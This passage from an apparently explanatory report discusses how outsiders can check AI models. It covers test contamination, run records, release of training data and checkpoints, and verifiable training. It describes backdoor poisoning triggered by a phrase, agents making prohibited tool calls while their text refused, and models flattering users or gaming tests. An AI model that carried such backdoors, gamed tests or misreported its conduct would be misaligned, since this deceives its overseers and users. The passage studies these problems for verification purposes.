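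Another option is to delay publication. The maker of M's test could use 500 questions for a year, replace them, and then publish the old set with its answer key. Outsiders could then check last year's scores, but customers would already have acted on them. If the test-maker published a hash of the question file at the start, anyone could later confirm that the questions hadn't been altered. The old and new questions would also need to be equally difficult for scores from different years to be comparable.

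For tests that remain public, OpenAI advises putting the files behind a password and including a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it. The password keeps out web crawlers even if the test-maker gives it to everyone. Neither measure stops someone from copying the questions to another site without the canary string, and the string works only if developers filter for it.

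OpenAI also favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark. These tests avoid some of the faults that come from reusing old bug reports, but they cost more, and outsiders still need a way to check the experts' work.

### What run records add

When a model fails a test, the run record can show whether it misunderstood the question, lost its connection or gave a correct answer that the grader rejected. OpenAI found the problem with the ARC-AGI-3 harness by reading Sol's attempts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* similarly describes models that passed a level without learning how the game worked.

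Run records also let other researchers ask questions that the original testers did not. Masters and colleagues used published results from GAP, a test of whether AI agents refuse harmful requests, without running any of the models again. The agent's written reply was safe in 4,855 cases, but in 1,002 of these (20.6%) the agent also made a tool call that the test prohibited. In nearly all of those 1,002 cases, the written reply refused the request. A safety score based only on written replies would have counted all 1,002 as successes.

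One proposal is for testers to publish a "rollout card" with the run records, the exact scoring rules and a list of what each score leaves out. The card can't stop a company from choosing the most flattering measure, but it gives others the material to calculate a different one. The proposal comes with 21 published collections in this format, 17 of which include run records.

Storing run records usually costs little. The MMLU records in this release take up 1.8 kilobytes per run, so M's 500 answers would need about a megabyte. Agent records are much larger. One collection from multi-agent systems takes up about four megabytes per run, or two gigabytes for 500 runs. Repeating the runs would nearly always cost more than storing the records, and may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn the model.

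Privacy can be a more serious obstacle. A test based on real customer conversations may contain names and addresses, and an agent's tool outputs may include passwords or private files. Removing these takes work, and another researcher may need the removed text to understand a failure. Publishing complete run records can also reveal a secret test, such as the hidden FrontierMath problems, because each record contains the question and often enough of the grader's response to work out the answer.

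Testers can use a rollout card to say that they have removed parts of the record, restricted access to it or released only results derived from it, and to explain why. Readers then at least know what is missing.

### Tests with hazardous questions

Some test questions in biology and cybersecurity are dangerous in themselves. A question about why a laboratory procedure failed, together with an expert's answer, may be practical advice for someone making a biological weapon. The danger varies more among cybersecurity tests. A capture-the-flag exercise on a practice system teaches skills that many public courses also teach, whereas a test that uses an unrepaired flaw in popular software would reveal the flaw to attackers. A record of a successful run can be more dangerous than the question because it contains a worked solution.

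If a developer publishes scores without this material, readers have to trust that the questions are sound. For example, a reader who saw only the published scores for gpt-oss could not have found the mistake that OpenAI had to correct in one of its biology tests.

Much of the surrounding information is safe to release. A developer can usually publish the number of questions, their broad topics, who wrote them, the general instructions, the harness and the scores of human experts. It should also report the number of refusals, because a model may refuse questions it could have answered correctly. Grading rules need more care, because the marking guide for a long answer may list the steps a correct answer should contain.

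The developer can also number each question and publish whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly, refused or crashed, without releasing any of the text. Outsiders could then recalculate the average under a different rule for failed runs and see which questions two models' results differ on. The GAP finding needed only labels of this kind. Outsiders could not tell from the labels whether a question was ambiguous or its answer key was wrong, so at least a few qualified people outside the company still need to see the questions.

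Researchers can also test the model with hazardous questions they write themselves. A similar score would support the developer's claim more strongly than re-examining the developer's questions would. If the score differs, it may be hard to tell whether the model or the test is responsible.

### Evaluation cards and the state of reporting

Run records are too long for most readers. An evaluation card is a shorter account of how a tester obtained a score, who reported it and what information is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that assembles such cards from leaderboards, test results and descriptions of benchmarks. The system covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

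The cards are meant to keep scores in context. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" actually refers to one part of a version called MATH-500. The system shows technical readers which settings are missing and gives policymakers the same warning in plain language.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. These settings included only the temperature and the maximum answer length, plus, for agentic tests, a few details about the harness and its limits. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside party reported, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers supplied none.

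Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations in the whole collection, so replication by a second party is rare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold does not account for chance. Each question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 points, so two honest testers can exceed the threshold if the model happens to get two more questions right in one run than in the other.

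These figures may make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. The system gathers most of its information automatically, so a card may omit a setting that a developer mentions in the appendix of a technical report. Earlier schemes asked evaluators to fill in long forms, and few did. Automatically collected cards take little work to produce, but they can't include anything that the tester never published. No result from the agentic tests in the collection came with a complete description of the harness's plan and limits.

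## Training data: what it explains and what it exposes

Even with M's test questions, harness, grading rules and run records, a checker needs the training data to find out whether M saw the 500 questions during training. The data can also help explain where M got a false belief or an odd turn of phrase. But it often contains other people's property, private details and dangerous text, so developers have stronger reasons to withhold it than to withhold most other components.

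### Kinds of training data

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with the data for every stage of their training. The data show how much these stages differ.

- Pretraining data is the bulk of the text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. A further 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material followed, in a stage called midtraining.
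- Fine-tuning data comprises instruction data (example dialogues and solved tasks) and preference data.
- Reinforcement-learning tasks are problems that come with a way to score the model's attempts, such as a known answer or a set of software tests.

Someone who wants to know where M picked up a false claim about history should probably search the pretraining data. If M flatters its users, the preference data is a better place to look, because people may have preferred flattering answers. If M writes code that passes tests without working, the fault may be in the reinforcement-learning tasks. A developer who publishes only the pretraining data leaves the flattery and the faulty code unexplained.

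Test questions can leak into training data at any stage. Midtraining accounted for less than 2% of Olmo 3's tokens, but that stage is full of mathematics problems, which are much more likely than an average web page to include questions from a mathematics test.

### Full copies, address lists, indexes and summaries

A developer can publish training data in several forms, which allow quite different checks.

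| Form | What outsiders can do with it | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Search for anything, count languages and sources, retrain | Confirm that the developer trained on exactly this copy |
| List of web addresses | See which sites the developer used and download what is still there | Recover pages that have changed or disappeared |
| Searchable index | Look up particular sentences, such as test questions | Retrain, or find patterns they didn't think to search for |
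| Summary | Learn the broad sources, languages and dates | Find out whether any particular document is included |

Storage is a fairly small obstacle to publishing a full copy of the training data. Solaiman and colleagues describe the Pile, a 1,346-gigabyte training dataset, as relatively accessible to host. Olmo 3's six trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, would take up about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

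It also matters which version of the data the developer publishes. Ettinger and colleagues released both a pool of nine trillion tokens of cleaned source text and the mix they used for pretraining, which may repeat some documents. Someone with only the pool would know that a document was available, but not how many times, if at all, the model was trained on it.

Some developers publish the web addresses of their training documents instead of the text, for legal reasons or to save storage. Such a list becomes less useful over time because the developer doesn't control the pages. Zingg and colleagues cite the books in RedPajama, a public dataset, which were removed by their host, and a collection of Finnish news whose licence changed. If one address in twenty stopped working each year, a researcher starting five years later could recover only about 77% of the documents. Private or disputed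 pages would probably be overrepresented among the missing documents, since owners are more likely to take them down. Publishing a hash of each document would let the researcher detect changed pages but not recover the originals.

An index lets outsiders search the training data without downloading it, but they have to trust the operator to have included everything. An index that returns whole passages exposes much the same material as a full copy, while one that reports only the number of matches exposes less.

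The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A newspaper may be able to learn from this summary that a developer used news sites.

### Correcting a score for leaked questions

Suppose a different model answers 400 of the same 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. Its developer has published the training data, and a search finds 100 of the questions in it, along with their answers. The model got 98 of these right. It therefore got 302 of the other 400 questions right, or 75.5%, which is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions.

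The corrected score, 75.5%, has a standard error of about 2.2 points. It would be too low if widely copied questions are easier than the rest, and too high if the search missed some leaked questions.

A search for exact text misses translated or reworded questions. A looser search, such as one for any eight words in a row, also flags questions that share only a stock phrase like "find the number of positive integers such that". Careful checkers therefore publish their matching rule and give the corrected score under both a strict and a loose version of it.

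Finding a question in the training data doesn't prove that the model benefited from it, since it may have been one passage among trillions of tokens. The scores are better evidence, because the model got 98 of the 100 leaked questions right, when at its usual success rate it would have got about 75.

### The dispute over Qwen's gains

In 2025 researchers studied a popular training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had open weights but closed data, and drew doubtful conclusions about it. In this method, the model answers a mathematics problem several times. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

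In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced correct rewards with random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Random rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues suggested that the training strengthened a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as computer code, without running the code, and tends to do better when it reasons this way. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%.

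Others doubted that the gains were real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed several such claims and objected that the starting scores were too low. They argued that training should beat what the model can already do without it when given a standard prompt containing a few solved examples.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template considerably lowered the base model's score, and that much of the model's apparent gain only restored its performance without the template.

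They also suspected that the test questions had been in Qwen's training data. Since they couldn't search that data, they gave the model the first 60% of each question and checked whether it could produce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

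Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. A model's ability to sometimes guess how a question ends would not explain why Qwen did so well on the older tests and failed completely on the two newer ones. These results are strong evidence of contamination, even though nobody outside Alibaba has seen the training documents.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them, but random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

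They attributed the difference to clipping, which limits how much training can change a token's probability. In their example, clipping takes effect once the probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so on balance clipping can only push its probability upwards. Memorised answers consist largely of such high-probability tokens, so even random rewards can strengthen them. A token at 0.5 usually stays between 0.4 and 0.6, where clipping has no effect.

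Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause and that they had ruled out Qwen's strength in mathematics as the explanation. That conclusion was probably too strong, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new, and they also had to use a different reward, which gave partial credit for close answers.

Later experiments found gains that leaked questions can't easily explain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reported similar improvements from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that the clipping effect was too small to teach a model anything useful. They argue that a stronger model gains more because it produces fewer wrong answers for the random rewards to reinforce. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes the gains to contamination, and describes the training as activating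 "memorization shortcuts".

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, whose data and checkpoints are public, to compare a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from five billion tokens later, early in midtraining. In each test, both checkpoints learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, its accuracy on newly generated problems rose by 0.6 points on average, and the later checkpoint's rose by 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

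Since both checkpoints saw the same answers and rewards, the number of wrong answers can't account for the difference between them. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training prompts contained no questions whose answers the model could recall. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, so it doesn't show how much accuracy usually rises.

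*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It adds that a test released before the model can make any reward look useful.

If the training data had been open, anyone could have searched it for the MATH-500 questions at the start and compared the model's gains on leaked and unleaked ones. This would have been a much more direct check, though it would not have settled all of this. Researchers had built a lot of work on Qwen because its weights were easy to download and its scores were high. Ettinger and colleagues noted that all the leading open research on this method used models with undisclosed training data. As an alternative, they published a set of reinforcement-learning problems after removing overlaps with Olmo 3's earlier training data.

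Researchers who work with closed-data models can take an easier precaution. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. If the control raises the score nearly as much as the real run does, the score is unreliable evidence that the method works, whatever caused the improvement.

### Tracing an answer to its source

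Open data also lets people look for the source of something a model has written. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that highlights passages in an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens.

The tool can search trillions of tokens this quickly because it uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text. To find a phrase, the software goes to the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For four trillion tokens this takes about 42 steps.

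If a model states that a bridge opened in 1931, a user with a tool for searching the model's training data can check whether the data contains that sentence and whether it came from an encyclopedia or a forum post. The tool's developers also used it to check whether a seemingly original expression was copied, and to find training examples of calculations that a model performed correctly.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The same phrase may occur in thousands of documents, or the model might have produced it without any of them. The developers claim only that the tool shows where a model "may have learned" a sequence of words. Testing the cause directly would require removing the documents and retraining the model, which is usually too expensive.

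The absence of a match proves even less, because a model can learn a fact from one wording and state it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates this with code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace outperformed a rival method on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than the rival did, because each new name broke the passage into short pieces that also occurred in many other documents.

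*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by an OLMo 2 model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. The low share is partly expected, because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it. Still, a list of matching phrases does little to explain why the model condemned a particular act.

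### What happened with LAION-5B

The image dataset LAION-5B is a clear example of both the value and the danger of open data. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion image addresses with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's dataset of image links included links to child sexual abuse material. Its researchers compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images and confirmed more than a thousand cases. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a version without the links that child-protection organisations had identified.

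The researchers could find these images because the list was public. If a company had collected the same images in secret, outsiders could not have searched them, and the company might never have looked. But for well over a year, the list had also given anyone who downloaded it the addresses of illegal images. People who fetched the images to train a model may have unknowingly stored copies, and LAION could not remove the old list from their computers.

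A developer can avoid much of this harm by checking images against the fingerprints of known abuse material before publishing a dataset. This won't find images that nobody has identified yet, so outside checks after publication are still useful.

### Personal data and copyright

Web text contains names, addresses, medical stories and leaked documents. Publishing a training dataset makes this information easier to search, even if it was already online. Keeping the dataset closed doesn't fully protect the people in it. Zingg and colleagues cite research that extracted training text from closed models using only queries.

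Developers can reduce the risk before or during training, but each method has drawbacks. Automatic removal of personal details misses some and deletes harmless text. Removing duplicate documents makes a model less likely to memorise a passage, but the published dataset still contains one copy. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one document can influence the model, but it requires a lot of computation and makes the model's answers noticeably less useful.

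If someone asks a developer to delete her data from a published dataset, the developer can remove it from the official version but not from copies others have made. The developer also cannot count on removing it from the trained model, because unlearning is as unreliable for personal details as it is for hazardous knowledge.

Copyright gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret. An author can search an open dataset for her novel, and if she finds it, she has very strong evidence that the developer used it. If a closed model was trained on the same novel, she will have a harder time proving it. Zingg and colleagues write that the legal basis for such claims is still unclear and that the uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. A developer that discloses its data can therefore face more legal risk than a competitor that used the same material and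 said nothing.

### Hazardous text and weak languages

A training dataset may include dangerous technical material, such as papers on making pathogens more harmful. Most of it will already be available elsewhere, so publishing a large general dataset probably adds little risk. Developers who filter such documents out of the training data can safely publish the remaining text, which lets outsiders check how well the filter worked. But they shouldn't publish the documents the filter removed, because that would save an attacker the work of finding them.

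Open training data can also help an attacker choose which language to use for harmful requests. Models tend to refuse such requests less reliably in languages that are rare in their training data, probably because they can process the language well enough to answer but not to detect the danger. An attacker can count the documents in each language and try the most promising ones first.

This advantage seems modest, since someone with access to the model can try twenty languages and see which works. The same counts can also help defenders. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that adding safety examples in more languages reduces the problem, and an outside researcher with the data could tell the developer where such examples are missing.

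### Why open data rarely reveals poisoning

An attacker can publish malicious documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train a model on them. In the 2025 experiments mentioned earlier, roughly 250 such documents were enough to poison models of quite different sizes, so a larger dataset doesn't necessarily prevent the attack. The poisoned models only switched to gibberish after a trigger phrase, and more damaging behaviour may be harder to plant.

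If each of the 250 documents had 1,000 tokens, they would make up one part in 24 million of a dataset of six trillion tokens. No one can read that much text, and a program can find the documents only if its user knows what to search for. Attackers can also disguise the documents. Zingg and colleagues describe attacks in which the poisoned text never states the planted behaviour directly, and others that keep it encrypted until the trigger appears. An outsider who searches an open dataset and finds nothing suspicious therefore has little evidence that it is free of poisoned documents.

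Open data is more useful once someone has noticed strange behaviour. If a particular phrase makes M leak passwords, investigators can search the data for that phrase and may find the documents responsible. They will still have trouble proving who put the documents there, because a dishonest developer can claim to have collected them from the web by accident.

Address lists are also vulnerable to tampering. An attacker who takes over an abandoned website on the list can replace its pages, and everyone who later downloads the dataset will get the new content. This could poison a model that someone else trains from the list, though the original developer's model would be unaffected.

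Zingg and colleagues suggest a partial defence against a dishonest developer. The developer would publish a hash of the full dataset and then use public random numbers to select the documents for training. Because the developer could no longer choose which documents the model sees, it would have to plant more poisoned ones, and outsiders would have a better chance of finding them. This only helps if the developer trains on the selected documents.

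### Open licences, partial releases and synthetic data

The simplest way to publish data legally is to train only on text that anyone may redistribute, such as out-of-copyright books, government documents and openly licensed work. This leaves out most recent books and journalism, so the model may know less about current subjects. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which high-quality proprietary data improved performance. Open licences don't protect privacy, since a freely licensed web page can still contain someone's address. Licences and access can also change. Some datasets used for Poro 34B, a Finnish model that Zingg and colleagues count as fully open, have since become inaccessible or had their licences revoked.

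Other developers publish most of their data and keep the rest private, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3. This lets them use licensed material, but it makes a search for leaked questions less reliable, because some may be in the private part. The private part may even be more likely to contain them, because it often consists of textbooks and other selected material. The developer can search it and publish the number of matches, which is better than nothing, but outsiders have to trust the result.

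A third option is synthetic data, which is written by another model. It avoids copying web pages directly and can supply many worked problems that would be expensive to commission from people. Much of Nemotron's mathematics and coding data for the later stages of training consists of model-written answers. Apertus, the Swiss model, was also trained on model-written answers, which another model helped to score against a charter of principles.

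A developer can publish every word of training text written by another model and still not know what shaped it. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which models inherited traits from the models that had written their training data. A fully open model may therefore pick up a bias that originated in a closed model's unpublished data. The open model's developer also can't tell whether the closed model's developer had the right to use all of that data.

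Synthetic data can also bring back contamination. Qwen2.5-Math had apparently memorised test questions, and if a developer asked a model like that to write practice problems, some might be test questions with a few words changed.

For these reasons, Zingg and colleagues count synthetic data as open only if the developer also explains how it was made. A useful explanation would include the name and version of the model that generated the data, the prompts, and the rules for discarding bad answers. If that model has open weights, other researchers can run it again and study what it tends to write. If the model was closed and its owner has since withdrawn it, they can study only the text it produced.

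## Training code and checkpoints: whether a model can be remade or its origin proved

A checker who has M's training data can search it for the 500 test questions. To remake M, she also needs the code that turned the data into weights. Even with both, she usually can't prove that M's published weights came from them.

### What a full recipe contains

A developer who wants others to be able to retrain its model has to publish more than the training program.

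| Component | What goes wrong in retraining without it |
|---|---|
| Data-processing and filter code | A team starting from the raw text removes different pages and duplicates, so it trains on different data |
| Training code and architecture | The team has to guess at details that can make training unstable |
| Settings and schedules | The same code and data produce a better or worse model |
| Data order and random seeds | The new run sees the documents in a different order, so nobody can compare it with the original step by step |
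| Logs | Crashes, restarts and changes made by hand stay hidden |
| Checkpoints | The team can't tell where its run departed from the original, and has to start from the beginning |
| Post-training code (for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | The team can remake the base model but not the finished assistant |

Someone who has the exact training text can retrain the model without the filter code, but still needs that code to find out what the developer removed or to rebuild the dataset from its sources.

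A short description of the training settings can be misleading. For their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues planned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for 5.93 trillion tokens, but stopped the first stage at 5.5 trillion. They then ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights. Anyone who followed the original plan in one continuous run would get a different model.

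Logs matter for a similar reason. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn. Engineering problems split its training into seven segments. The training code also skipped five steps whenever the gradients grew too large, which happened twice. A team that didn't know this rule would diverge from the original run at step 1,782.

The Olmo 3 release includes every component in the table. Other releases called fully open may not, because there is no consensus on whether an open pipeline has to include settings, logs or checkpoints, according to Zingg and colleagues. White and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of this material a developer releases, and "openness" only for the licences.

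### What retraining costs

A common estimate of the computation needed for pretraining is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations, so the total is two plus four, or six, per parameter.

Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.15 × 10^24 operations. An accelerator that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need 800,000 hours. At $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, that would cost $1.6 million.

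Olmo 3 cost more than this. Ettinger and colleagues report 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or nearly 1.4 million accelerator-hours, which they price at $2.75 million. The first stage alone took about 977,000 accelerator-hours. It would have taken about 780,000 at the full reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each accelerator, so crashes and other problems took up about a fifth of the time. Post-training took another nine days, partly because the team repeated stages with different learning rates to find the best one. The total leaves out 21 more days on 224 accelerators, used for the improved Olmo 3.1.

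The formula also gives a somewhat low estimate for the Swiss model Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters. The estimate is 4.4 million hours for 15 trillion tokens, while *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million.

These figures cover training with a recipe that the developers had mostly worked out on smaller models. A complete recipe lets others skip that research. Without one, they may have to pay for many failed attempts before they get a model worth comparing with the original.

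### Why the result is similar but not the same

Two training runs with the same data and code usually start with different random weights and process the documents in a different order. Fixing the random seeds removes these differences, but rounding still varies with the hardware and software, as it does when people run a trained model. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference at step 10 affects every later step.

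van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much the seeds matter. They took five sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size they added nine new runs to the existing one, with the same data, code and settings but different seeds.

Accuracy was mostly stable across the ten runs of each size. The individual answers were much less so. To compare them, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

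κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa between runs settled at about 0.5. If a test has four equally popular options, c is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs chose the same answer on 62.5% of the questions. On a test of 500 questions like M's, they would differ on about 188 while getting similar scores.

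Two of the ten largest models had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had spikes in prediction error during training. A checker who retrains M once and gets 60% instead of 70% therefore can't tell whether the company misdescribed its recipe or she had an unlucky run. To find out, she would have to retrain M several times, at full cost each time.

A 32-billion-parameter model is almost 80 times the size of the largest model in this study, and nobody has published a comparable set of runs at that size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public.

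### What checkpoints show without retraining

Checkpoints let researchers study how a model developed without paying to train it. Each original Pythia run has 154 checkpoints. The first was saved before training began, and they are closest together early in training, when the model changes fastest.

Using these checkpoints and new ones of their own, van der Wal and colleagues found that models of every size began to answer better than chance around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models learned grammatical gender and, at the same time, developed a strong preference for male words. The final weights alone could not have shown this timing. The researchers warn that the tests of gender bias are not very reliable, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

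More recent models, trained on far more data, have allowed similar research. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten OLMo 2 checkpoints, spaced between 1 billion and about 4 trillion training tokens, to find out when the model's activations begin to predict activity in the left half of the human brain better than in the right. This happened as the model became competent at grammar. The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints.

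Newer releases also include checkpoints from later stages of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints from Olmo 3's three pretraining stages and seven from the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues write that Marin, a fully open model from Stanford, and Apertus also let researchers study intermediate stages. The earlier experiment with random rewards compared two neighbouring OLMo 2 checkpoints, so it would have been impossible with only the final weights.

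Even an untrained checkpoint can be useful. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) examined models that predict how electricity flows through a grid. The researchers compared trained and untrained versions of the same network to see whether training had reduced its inconsistencies or made them worse. With the code and the recipe alone, they could have tested only the untrained version.

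Checkpoints could help test M for contamination. Suppose its score on the 500 questions rises from 52% to 68% during midtraining, and a search finds many of the questions in the midtraining data. The checker could go back to the checkpoint before midtraining, remove the questions from the data and repeat only that stage. For a model of Olmo 3's size and 100 billion tokens, this would take about 14,000 accelerator-hours, or $28,000, instead of more than a million dollars.

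To continue training exactly as the original run did, a researcher needs the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. A checkpoint in OPEN-1B's format takes ten bytes per parameter, or 320 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters. A hundred of these checkpoints would fill 32 terabytes, which partly explains why developers don't publish more.

### Why users can't trace the weights to the recipe

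Reproducible builds are a good way to check where open-source software came from. Anyone can compile the published source code under controlled conditions and compare the result bit by bit with the version the developer distributes. Most users never do this, but they benefit when others do, because a mismatch is evidence that anyone can confirm.

Zingg and colleagues argue that retraining an AI model is not a practical way to verify its origin. Retraining costs too much for nearly everyone, and even an honest developer's weights would not match the retrained weights bit for bit.

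Suppose a developer publishes a clean dataset but secretly trains its model on that dataset plus 250 poisoned documents. A checker who retrains on the published data will get different weights, but she would have even if the developer had been honest. Her model will probably score about the same as the developer's on ordinary tests, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

The same problem affects claims about privacy and safety. A developer can publish code that removes personal details from the training data. An auditor can confirm that the code works, but not that the developer used it for this model. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government could approve parts of a training recipe that weren't used to make the model.

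Software builds also require a user to trust the build tools and the other programs that the code depends on, but a fully open model requires the user to trust much more.

### Proof-of-learning and zero-knowledge proofs

In proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide changes within that allowance. Donaghy and colleagues point out that such checks could miss a backdoor, because planting one takes only a few documents. Zingg and colleagues call the method fragile, citing the 2023 paper *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*.

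A zero-knowledge proof of training would be much stronger. The developer first publishes hashes of the data and the weights, so that it can't change them later. It then computes a proof that running the training program on that data produces those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data, which would suit a developer whose data contains medical records. The user would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it. The proof would not show that the data was harmless.

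Proving how a model was trained requires a great deal of computation. At the speed of the system mentioned earlier, which proves a model's answers one token at a time, proving 6 trillion training tokens would take 500 million years, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model. Developers could split the work among many machines and use faster methods, but Zingg and colleagues still consider such proofs too expensive for them.

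### Repeating the training exactly

Verifiable training removes the rounding differences, so an honest repeat gives exactly the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes that an auditor repeat the training and compare results with the company that trained the model. If the results differ, the auditor and the company compare them at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they diverged, and so on. For a run of about 81,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first disputed step. The researchers got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

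*Verde* (2025) applies a similar procedure to disputes between companies that rent out computing power. It comes with RepOps, a Gensyn library that performs each calculation in the same order on any supported hardware.

Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for 29.5 days. Zingg and colleagues cite this training run as evidence that verifiable training works for models with about a billion parameters.

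Besides fixing the order of additions, RepOps makes all chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, as some already do. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same seed, so RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the list of documents, whereas ordinary data-loading software changes the order when the number of chips changes.

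Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. To check a step, an auditor starts from the most recent checkpoint before it and rebuilds the same batches of text. She does the work of each of the 48 accelerators in turn on a single machine, adds up the gradients in the original order and updates the weights. If the hash of her result matches the published one, the step is genuine.

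At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 2.4 years for the whole run. They therefore propose dividing the audit among many volunteers. About 800 people with an H100 each could check every step in a little over a day, but a partial check could miss tampering. If the developer tampered with only one of the roughly 810 segments between checkpoints, auditors who checked 100 segments at random would have a 12% chance of finding it.

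Training this way was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software on the same machines, or nearly seven times slower when the time Gensyn spent computing hashes at every step is included. OPEN-1B also scored worse than OLMo 2 1B, averaging 25.4 against 31.9, but OLMo 2 had ten times as much training data, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with reproducibility. If a fivefold slowdown also applied to the 32-billion-parameter model above, its pretraining would cost $8 million instead of $1.6 million.

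An auditor can be certain which documents the developer used, but not that all of them are harmless. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what she can know when they claim she can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". They also describe RepOps as proprietary, so auditors may depend on Gensyn's own software to check Gensyn's model.

OPEN-1B is a base model, and post-training may be harder to repeat. In reinforcement learning, one program usually writes the model's answers and another adjusts the weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answers. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* explains that training amplifies these differences. It also demonstrates a run in which both programs calculated exactly the same values, though with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters.

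### Attested hardware

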